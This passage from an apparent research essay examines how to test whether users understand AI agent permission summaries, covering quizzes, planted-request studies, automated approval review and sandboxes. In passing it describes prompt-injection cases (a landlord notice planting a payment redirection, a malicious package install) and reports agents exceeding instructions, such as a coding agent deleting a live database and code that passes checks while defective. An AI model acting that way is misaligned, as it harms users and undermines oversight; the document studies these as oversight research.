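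Researchers can also ask people afterwards what the summary contained. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* scored recall and understanding separately. Participants showed recall by picking the answer that matched the consent document exactly, and understanding by picking the right interpretation of a statement. The translator could pass a recall test by remembering that her grant lasts "30 days" and still not realise that the agent can read an email that arrives in the third week.

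Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared several signs of attention with the defects people caught. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent, and recorded their gaze, typing and heart rate. In two of each person's tasks, the agent wrote code that was wrong but passed the automatic checks (a "silent defect"). The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

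Seventy-one tasks with a silent defect produced usable results. People did some checking beyond the required step in 65 of them, but they fixed the defect in only 28. In 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five others they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

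A check can miss the defect it is meant to find. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing the code with a cancelled charge would not expose this defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Most of the recorded signals did not reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it. Across all tasks, people's eyes stopped on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measures showed no reliable difference. Time was a better indicator, as people spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of those extra minutes probably went on fixing the code, so they may be a result of noticing the defect as well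 as a cause.

The study concerned finished code, and the success rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. A company testing a permission summary could still easily make the mistake of measuring activity, such as whether a user scrolls to the bottom and opens every "details" panel. To evaluate the request, the user has to compare it with the task she assigned.

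### Asking people what they understood

Asking people whether they understood is the simplest way to measure understanding, but their answers are a poor guide. In the programming study, people missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026), 275 adults in Romania read about a medical procedure and answered eight questions on it. The correlation between how well they thought they had understood and how well they scored was only 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People who were willing to sign the consent form scored no better than the others.

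Asking whether someone has any questions has the same weakness, because a person who missed an important fact may not know to ask about it. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88 percent of research staff reported confirming participants' understanding, most of them by asking whether participants had questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no confirmation of understanding in nearly 83 percent of them.

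A quiz is better, but its format strongly affects the score. *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* (MacQueen, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 80 women in Tanzania. A research assistant read each woman the same consent form for an imaginary trial of an HIV prevention pill. Half the women then judged 39 statements true or false, and the other half explained the trial in their own words while an interviewer marked which of the same 39 points they covered.

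| Measure | Average score out of 39 |
|---|---|
| True or false | 32.4 |
| Own words | 23.8 |
| Points rated easy to understand | 33.4 to 34.4 |

Lucky guesses could explain much of the gap between the two tests. Someone who guesses at true-or-false statements gets about half of them right, so 6.6 wrong answers suggest about 6.6 lucky ones. That would leave 25.8 points that the women knew, close to the 23.8 they could explain. The open questions may also have underestimated what the women knew, because a single question and its follow-ups covered eight benefits of the trial, and people rarely list everything they know.

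The question format can even change which idea seems hardest. In *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, 35 adults answered closed and open questions about four difficult ideas. Of the four, the risk of a false positive test scored highest on closed questions (0.84 out of 1) and lowest on open ones (0.4). The reverse was true for the need for contraception. A company that used only one format could therefore rewrite the wrong line of its manifest. Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012), in *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, describe a sensible compromise that uses true-or-false questions for simple ideas and open scenarios for complex ones.

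Medical researchers have also developed standard questionnaires, but *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure an informed choice. Researchers often wrote their own questions and gave little evidence that the questions worked.

One of the better-tested questionnaires, the Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC), has 20 questions on what people know and 14 on how well they think they understood. On the knowledge part, a correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns nothing. Someone who is unsure about every question gets the same average as someone who gets half right and is confidently wrong about the rest. The second person is in more danger when granting permissions, because she has no reason to look up what she got wrong. A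 test of how well people understand a permission manifest should report wrong and unsure answers separately.

The quiz should also include some actions that the agent can't take. If every action in it is permitted, a person who says yes to everything gets full marks. *Participants’ understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* describes a Japanese version of the QuIC that guards against this tendency to agree by making "disagree" the correct answer to four of its 16 knowledge questions.

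In teach-back, the person who explained something asks the listener to explain it back, corrects any mistakes and checks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appear to work best for improving consent before surgery, though few studies have tested teach-back in surgery. An app could ask the user to type what she thinks the agent may do, then point out what she missed. Only her first answer would measure how well the summary informed her, because later answers would also reflect the correction. Few people would put up with this before every task, but it could suit a first connection to a bank account.

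### A sample test

Suppose the translator's app shows her this manifest on a Monday:

- read any email you received from July to September
- read one bank account's transactions for the same months
- send messages to your accountant and no one else
- buy and delete nothing
- access ends on Friday; you can end it sooner in Settings

A short test could cover six topics. The table shows an invented user's answers, scored in two ways. Lenient scoring gives a point for any answer that is at least partly right, while strict scoring gives a point only if the answer is complete and contains nothing false.

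| Topic | Question | Full answer | User's answer | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Which emails can the agent open? | Any you received from July to September | "Ones with receipts" | 1 | 0 |
| Forbidden acts | Can it delete a duplicate receipt, or ask a client for a missing one? | Neither | "No, neither" | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | What is the most harmful thing it could do within these limits? | Send private emails or bank details to the accountant | "Get the total wrong" | 0 | 0 |
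| Duration | If you close the app tonight, can it read your mail tomorrow? | Yes, until Friday | "Yes, until it's finished" | 1 | 0 |
| Onward sharing | Who could it send your bank transactions to? | The accountant and no one else | "Only my accountant" | 1 | 1 |
| Revocation | How can you stop it early, and what would that not undo? | In Settings; it would not undo messages already sent | "In Settings" | 1 | 0 |

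The user gets five out of six points with lenient scoring and two with strict scoring. Both scores are fair, but they measure different things. Like many phone users in the Android quiz, she understands roughly what she has authorized but doesn't know the limits.

Strict scoring can also make people seem to understand less than they do. Felt and colleagues tested the Android label "Read SMS or MMS" with two sets of answers. When only one of the listed answers was correct, 24 of 77 people got the question fully right. When two were correct, none of 54 people did, although 30 ticked "read text messages you've sent" and 25 ticked "read text messages you've received". Some may have understood the permission but assumed that they should choose only one answer.

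A pass mark does not show these choices. In *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, women could sign the consent form for HIV screening only after answering at least six of eight questions adequately. If the pass mark here were also three-quarters, the invented user would pass under lenient scoring and fail under strict scoring. In both cases, her total would not show that she missed the worst-case question, which matters most here because it is the only one that requires her to combine the lines about reading and sending.

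A quiz's answer key should be based on the product's actual behavior as well as its manifest. If a quiz had been scored by the name of the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, a user who correctly predicted that Claude would draft an email without asking would have been marked wrong.

### Predicting what a grant covers

People can correctly repeat what a permission means and still be unable to apply it, so a simple teach-back can miss misunderstandings that a test of prediction would reveal. In the coffee-shop study, one participant asked the researchers what the permission to send text messages meant and correctly repeated their explanation. Minutes later, the researchers asked her whether the app could send texts without her knowledge. She looked at the permission again, hesitated and incorrectly said no.

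In a prediction test, people decide whether the grant covers each of several new cases. For the translator's manifest, the cases could include opening a doctor's email from August, reading a receipt that arrived in October and forwarding a bank statement to a client. Some cases should be easy and others close to a limit of the grant. People who guess on yes-or-no questions will get about half right, so researchers should also ask for a reason.

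Unlike the number of wrong answers, the reasons people give for them can show a company which line misled people and needs fixing. In the coffee-shop study, eleven people wrongly thought their apps could send texts. Two of them thought internet access included this ability, and four thought a permission under the heading "Phone calls" did.

Prediction tests still make the problem easier than it is in practice, because the researcher chooses which action to ask about. The translator may also predict correctly that the agent can send her bank details to her accountant, but would not mind if it did.

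### Stopping a planted violation

The most direct test is to have the agent request permission for something it shouldn't do and see whether the person refuses. The request has to be harmless even if someone approves it, as it was in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

A company could use the same method on its own staff. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks periodically insert harmless but clearly incorrect proposals into an agent's work, intercept them, and count how many the reviewers catch. They would also look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If the records showed that reviewers were approving proposals reflexively, they would classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when needed, even if its settings required a person to approve every important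 action.

This is a good principle, because it judges oversight by what reviewers do. But a decision alone doesn't show what someone understood. In the experiment with fake software, some people noticed the misspelled name and installed the program anyway.

A medical questionnaire called the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice offers a way to sort these cases. According to Sprosen and colleagues, it combines eight questions about a screening test, four about the person's attitude to having it, and a record of whether they had it. The choice counts as informed only if the person knows enough about the test and their action matches their attitude. Declining the test can therefore be an informed choice if the person understands it and doesn't want it.

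Researchers could classify approvals of an agent's requests in the same way:

| Knew what the request would do? | Wanted it done? | What an approval means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An informed approval |
| Yes | No | A lapse, or pressure to approve |
| No | Yes | An approval that happened to suit her |
| No | No | A failure of oversight |

The categories depend on how much knowledge researchers count as enough, and medical studies have used different thresholds. Researchers also have to ask the extra questions after the decision, because asking them earlier would alert people to the problem.

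### Better judgement or more refusals?

A permission screen can reduce unsafe approvals by helping people recognise bad requests or by making them refuse more requests of all kinds. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. For permission requests, refusing an unsafe action is a hit and refusing a benign one is a false alarm.

The theory assumes that each request strikes the person as more or less suspicious, and that she refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. Unsafe requests seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, two numbers describe her behaviour:

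d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. It is zero for someone who can't tell good requests from bad ones, however many she refuses. The second, c, called the criterion, is the position of her threshold. It is positive if she leans towards approving and negative if she leans towards refusing.

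The four-screen study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reported decisions on both unsafe and benign actions, so we can calculate d′ and the criterion from its results. With the conventional prompt, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe actions (45.0 percent) and 10 of 120 benign ones (8.3 percent). The z values for these rates are −0.13 and −1.38, so d′ is 1.26 and the criterion is 0.75.

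| Screen | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People got better at telling unsafe actions from benign ones as the screens improved, but they also refused more readily. If people using the ledger had refused only 8.3 percent of benign actions, as they did with the conventional prompt, a d′ of 1.77 means they would have stopped about 65 percent of unsafe ones. By this estimate, about 20 points of the 31-point improvement in stopping unsafe actions came from better judgement, and the other 11 came from a greater readiness to refuse.

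These figures are rough. The gain of 0.52 in d′ could be zero, since its margin of error would be about ±0.54 even if all the decisions were independent. Each person made several decisions, so the actual margin is wider.

Pooling people's answers also distorts d′. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2. One leans towards approving, with 50 percent hits and 2 percent false alarms, and the other leans towards refusing, with 98 percent hits and 50 percent false alarms. Their combined rates are 74 and 26 percent, which give a d′ of only 1.28. Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but needs more data, because someone who refuses all six unsafe actions has a hit rate of 100 percent, for which z is infinite. A statistical model that estimates each person's judgement and threshold together is a better solution.

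The criterion probably depends on how common bad requests are. In the study, half of the actions were unsafe, so people had good reason to be suspicious. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, someone with the ledger group's rates would refuse about 142 good requests and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the bad one. Most users would soon start approving more requests.

Anthropic's testers went from refusing 17 percent of dangerous commands to 5 percent, but we can't tell what changed without their false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary commands they refused. If that rate stayed at 3 percent, their d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, meaning they became much worse at telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones. If it fell from 3 to 0.5 percent, their d′ stayed at about 0.93 and they became more willing to approve any command. A company might write clearer prompts to address the first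 problem, or show fewer prompts to address the second.

### How many people a study needs

The four-screen study was too small to show whether the ledger, with 24.2 percent unsafe approvals, was really better than the log, with 32.5 percent. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference if it is real. With the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is roughly

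n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. For 32.5 and 24.2 percent, this comes to about 455.

Several decisions by one person provide less information than the same number by different people, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is r, researchers need to multiply the number of decisions required for independent responses by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With six unsafe actions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2. The study would then need about 910 decisions, or roughly 150 people, in each group, but it had 20. With that sample, the ledger would have had to cut unsafe approvals from 32.5 percent to about 12 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

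Adding more decisions per person reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the study would still need about 120 people per group with 12 unsafe actions each, and at least 91 however many actions were added. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, so researchers should first estimate the correlation in a pilot study.

A study would need even more people to show that a new screen doesn't make people much less likely to approve benign actions. Suppose the true approval rate for these actions is 87 percent with both screens. To rule out a drop of more than five percentage points with the same power, the study would need about 240 people per group, each judging six benign actions. A sample like this would be easy to collect in real use, because nearly all requests are benign.

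### A six-week test with people's own tasks

No published study of agents combines these measures, but a company that already has many users could run such a study. It would recruit regular users of an agent and describe the research as a study of how they work with it, without mentioning permissions, because instructions can easily change how careful people are. Yan, for example, told participants to answer carefully and to make decisions as if they were "supervising a new assistant", a reminder few people receive on an ordinary working day.

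Participants would use the agent for their own tasks over six weeks. The company would randomly assign half of them to see an authority manifest before each task and half to start without one. Both groups would have the same software-enforced limits and see the same kinds of runtime prompts. The company would need the group without a manifest to interpret the quiz scores as well as the decisions. Many people could guess that an agent sorting expenses will read receipts, so a correct answer doesn't show that they learned it from a summary.

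Once a week, at a random moment, the agent would appear to request something outside the limits, such as sending a bank statement to a client. Approving the request would have no effect. Each person would see six requests, so the study would need about 150 people per group to detect a difference like the one between the log and the ledger. Beforehand, the researchers would give other people plenty of time and full information to judge the requests, and keep only the ones nearly everyone refused. This would avoid arguments over cases like the airport call in Yan's experiment, which many people were happy to approve.

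The planted requests should also be rare because a person who has just caught one may well be on guard for the next. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so this is only a hint.

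| When | What participants do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Answer ordinary requests and one planted request a week | Hits, false alarms and changes over time |
| After the first manifest, in a separate group | Take the sample test | Understanding at the time of approval |
| End of week 6 | Take the sample test and predict new cases | Understanding after repeated use |
| One month later | Take a reworded test | What people still remember |

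The early test needs a separate group because the questions would make people more careful. Feedback could have a similar effect. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent in the next three. People checked about as often as before, but they chose better what to check. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

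For the same reason, researchers should not give participants the answers until after the last test. In *Recruiting to Clinical Trials on the Telephone*, researchers tested pregnant women two days after they received information about a trial, and again two and a half months after they gave birth. The women saw the correct answers after each test. This was fair to them, but the later test therefore also measured the effect of the corrections. But if a participant's answers in a study of agents show that a real permission is putting her at risk, the researchers should tell her immediately.

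When a product has automated review, researchers should also measure what people catch that the review misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the review missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those 116. Counting all the commands people stopped would overstate their contribution, because the software would have blocked many of them anyway.

At the end, the researchers would tell participants which requests they had planted, show them their answers, and confirm that none of the requests had taken effect. MacQueen and colleagues similarly debriefed participants after their imaginary HIV trial, to make sure no one believed she had joined a real one. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data, and should get help revoking any access their agents no longer need, since by then some will have learned what they had approved.

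## If few people read closely, what can a permission summary still do?

Some companies have stopped relying on users to read every request. In November 2026, Amazon added a setting called "Approve for me" to its coding agent Kiro. With it on, a model approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and leaves uncertain cases to the user. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users had approved 97.1 percent of requests in a sample week, almost the same rate as Claude Code's users.

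If few users read permission summaries closely, a company could ask better questions, predict each user's answers, or limit the agent so that less depends on those answers. The summary would serve a different purpose in each case.

### Asking fewer and better questions

The case for repairing consent is that only the user knows what she wants. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that no model, however capable, can supply information missing from a request. When the translator asks an agent to "sort my expenses," she doesn't say whether she minds it opening letters from her doctor. The paper cites research in which agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74 percent better on their tasks.

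On this view, people make poor approval decisions because companies ask too often and too vaguely. The results for the ledger screen support this, but people using it still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Better questions reduce mistakes, but answering them well still takes attention that a busy person may not give.

The paper also argues from industry practice, noting that in April 2026 none of the 21 products it examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That argument soon became outdated. GitHub made automated review generally available in its Copilot agent in October, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*. By November 12, interactive sessions of Claude Code started in automated review on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). These products still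 accept rules from users, so the point about missing information still holds, but companies no longer agree that a person should make most of the decisions.

### Letting a model decide

Anthropic's version, called auto mode, uses fixed rules to allow low-risk actions such as reading files. A classifier, here a language model, decides whether to allow or block the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them.

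The best argument for automated review is that it stays as effective late in a long session as at the start. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the planted commands, and that rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. The human testers blocked 13.6 percent. Automated review stopped 800 commands that a person had approved.

It did less well on real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions. In March 2026, it missed 17 percent of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

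In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Automated review therefore still depends on consent, because a model has to infer what the user agreed to. A precise manifest could help. But if the translator approved "send messages for you" without reading it, the model might treat that line as consent to every message.

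Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret because it covers only work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 2.4 percent of sessions under automated review contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3 percent under manual approval. Two equally safe modes could produce similar figures. If each mode had six harmful sessions in 10,000, all of them flagged, but the systems flagged 100 manual sessions in total and 250 automated ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6 percent for manual approval and 2.4 percent for automated review.

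Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. People working on live databases might have kept manual approval because a mistake there would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it was. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. The article doesn't say how many sessions each group had, so we can't calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance. The planted-command experiment is better evidence that automated review catches more, because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

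In an outside evaluation of prompt injection, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But without permission checks, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test mainly shows that the models themselves resisted the attacks. Review made a larger measured difference for OpenAI's Codex, cutting the success rate from 19 to 5.8 percent.

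### Judging commands without their effects

A model that reads only a command can miss its hidden effects, just as a person can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files changed and whether the command read passwords or tried to reach the internet. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace and tells the agent why.

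The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark and on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file. Each of the 102 had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| Approval system | Harm in benchmark tasks | Harm in hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
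| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because the agent and reviewing model were the same in both. Both models came from companies other than Anthropic, so the results don't show how often auto mode fails with Anthropic's own. A stricter reviewer wouldn't be enough, because without the record of effects, Caper's reviewing model couldn't distinguish the harmless twins from the dangerous tasks and blocked 62 percent of the harmless ones.

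*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much unnecessary authority an approval system leaves open. In one task, an agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a rent payment. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect a different payment to an attacker. Both actions use the same payment tool, so an approver has to check the payment and the recipient as well as the tool.

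The researchers tested each approval system on many actions that a task didn't need, weighting them by potential harm from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. By this measure, auto mode allowed 30 percent of the unnecessary authority, while approving every use of the tools a task required would have allowed 36 percent. Auto mode's result covers fewer actions because its agent didn't attempt all of them. Anthropic also designed it to stop dangerous actions, not every unneeded one. Even so, the translator shouldn't assume that automated review will keep an agent to the minimum her task requires.

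Users also can't easily tell how a reviewer will decide. Auto mode's source code isn't public, though users can print its default rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the policy for Codex is in a public repository. Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them, but no one can predict from the text exactly how a model will apply them. A summary could at least tell users that a model will decide, which kinds of action it blocks, and where to see what it has allowed.

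### Predicting the user's answer

A system that predicts users' choices scored much better on the same test, at 8 percent. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes this system, which was built from 205 people's answers to invented requests for their data. It gives a language model the person's earlier answers and adds recommendations based on people who answered similarly. One person may happily share a calendar that another considers private. If each person's choices are consistent, software could apply that person's preferences without asking the same question again.

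The system predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69 percent of the time, because people had allowed that share of the requests in the test. Without a record of a person's earlier answers, the system was right 66.9 percent of the time.

The errors also differ in how much harm they do. At the reported rates, in 1,000 requests the system would share data the person wanted to withhold about 47 times, and withhold data the person would have shared about 103 times. The user can fix a wrong refusal by granting access later, but no one can reliably take back a bank record that has reached a stranger. The system was least accurate for some of the most sensitive data, with 59 percent accuracy for payment details.

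A company could let the system decide only when its confidence is high. In the test, this raised accuracy to 94.4 percent, but the system answered only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. The test also excluded "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of all responses and were presumably the cases in which people most wanted to decide for themselves.

It is also unclear what past clicks show. The study's privacy questions and warnings probably made participants answer more carefully than people do when approving requests during a working day. A system trained on Kiro's approval history could match 97 percent of users' decisions by approving everything, without learning which requests those users had read.

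Even considered answers may be poor guides to what people need to share. Participants often allowed access to data that the task didn't require, and an accurate predictor of their choices would repeat those mistakes. *Ajar* also tested the predictor with a history of only correct decisions, which no real user would supply. The unnecessary authority it allowed fell from 8 to 2 percent, but it also blocked more of the actions that tasks needed.

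Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with phone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* More than 300 people wrote short statements of their privacy preferences, and a model used each statement to decide on permission requests. With the statements, the model agreed with many users more often, but its decisions were sometimes less safe because people tended to grant too much access.

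When a user and the model disagreed, the user preferred the model's choice on reflection 49 percent of the time. Some people had probably noticed their own mistakes, but Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* reports that the model's explanations also persuaded some people to support unsafe decisions. If a company used such changes of mind as training data, the model would partly be learning from its own advice.

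### Limits that don't depend on approval

All three approaches can let a bad action through, so some critics would rather restrict what the agent can do. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, argues that coding agents should run by default in a sandbox, an isolated environment where fixed rules restrict file access and internet connections. He distrusts using another model to protect against prompt injection, because that model's decisions can vary. In August, Willison gave the example of project instructions that tell an agent to install a package before running its tests. The installation looks routine, but the package steals the user's data.

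A sandbox with no access to private data or the internet would contain that attack even if the user and the reviewing model both approved it. Similarly, if the payment service caps the total spending of the translator's agent at $50, careless approval can't cost her more than that in purchases. A company can also keep deleted files for a month, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, so that a user has time to notice a mistake.

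OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes limits the company sets for its staff. Codex can only read or make changes within a workspace, and it can connect to expected websites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Automated review handles only the actions that would cross these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration with 10,000 actions, of which 720 go to review, seven end in a denial and three reach the user.

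Some actions may be dangerous enough to block even if the user approves them. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", which includes sending code or passwords to outsiders. This makes one careless click less dangerous, but a determined user can still run the command herself or leave auto mode.

The main objection to these limits is that useful work often has to cross them. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and internet access breaks the isolation. An agent that answers clients' email must be able to send email, and a sandbox can't block only the bad replies. Reversal is also incomplete, since restoring a file doesn't undo the leak of a password.

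Someone also has to choose the limits well. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* attributes to settings that gave the agent access to the database during development. Fixed limits are still the best protection against irreversible losses. They leave fewer decisions to the user's consent, and the ones that remain are those that most need the user's knowledge.

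### Summaries for people who do read

A summary can protect people who never read it if someone else does. Suppose 500 people connect the same agent to their mailboxes and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing an unjustified permission. If they notice independently, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them will. That person could complain to the company or warn others in a review. In the 2011 survey of Android users, four times as many people had looked at an app's reviews as at its permissions.

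This works best for text that many people see, such as the screen for connecting an account. If an agent writes a new manifest for every task, the translator may be the only person who sees hers. Companies could therefore publish their standard permissions, with a history of changes, for researchers and journalists to compare. The few people who read closely are also more useful if they can report a problem easily and someone at the company has to respond.

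In a workplace, an administrator can read a permission summary once for everyone. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A mistake in such a setting also affects everyone, so the setting deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary permission prompt.

A summary can also specify limits for software to enforce. Programmers often write limits for Claude Code in a text file that the agent reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that the product's built-in controls could enforce only 16.6 percent of the security rules in such files, and suggests the true share is lower. A control can block a named folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains. Unless a summary marks such rules as instructions that the controls can't enforce, it could mislead even the readers who might warn others.

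The same list can also be a place to revoke access, even for someone who ignored it at first. Few people look through permission settings without a reason, but someone who has just seen her agent send a strange email has a good one. She needs to find the relevant permission quickly, see when the agent last used it, and revoke it with one click. An occasional reminder about unused permissions would help people who never notice anything wrong.

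### Who is responsible for an unread approval?

After something goes wrong, a record of the summary can help establish what the user allowed, but it can also give a company an easy way to blame the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users already carry almost the entire burden of oversight and have almost none of the tools they need to do it well. They also argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. A company that shows users hundreds of prompts may therefore help cause the inattention it later blames them for.

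A click doesn't prove that someone read or understood a permission summary. Suppose the translator's agent sends her bank records to a client. Her original manifest included "send messages for you", so the company could say that she authorised it. But the record of her approval would also show that the company requested a permission the task didn't need, and that her only alternative was to cancel the whole task. A fair record would include the exact screen and the choices on it, the number of prompts she had answered that day, the limits that software enforced, and the agent's actions.

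Responsibility should depend on what each party knew and could have prevented. The company chose the default permissions and could have tested whether people understood them, while the translator could do little about either. She would bear more responsibility if she had approved a message that clearly showed the client's name and the attached bank statement, or turned off a safeguard after a clear warning. In a workplace, Mitchell and colleagues want employers to train the people who supervise agents, rotate them to protect their attention, and help them keep their skills. An employer that does none of this has a weak case for blaming the person who approved the action.

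### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its outputs, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine suggests), and override or stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a company could comply without runtime prompts if its staff could monitor and stop the agent effectively. Approving a prompt without reading it would contribute little to compliance, since the overseer would have interpreted nothing.

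The translator's expense agent would probably not count as high-risk. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies therefore need to check which date now applies.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sets a separate standard for consent to the use of personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company must be able to show that the person consented. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent, partly because a user might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box.

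The law doesn't require a company to prove that someone read every line. A deliberate click below a clear and specific request could therefore be valid even if the person skipped the text. Close reading might not make consent valid if the request is vague and bundles unneeded permissions. The GDPR also lets companies use data without consent when it is necessary to provide a service the person has requested. That rule may cover the agent's use of the translator's bank records to sort her expenses, but it would not cover using them to advertise loans to her.
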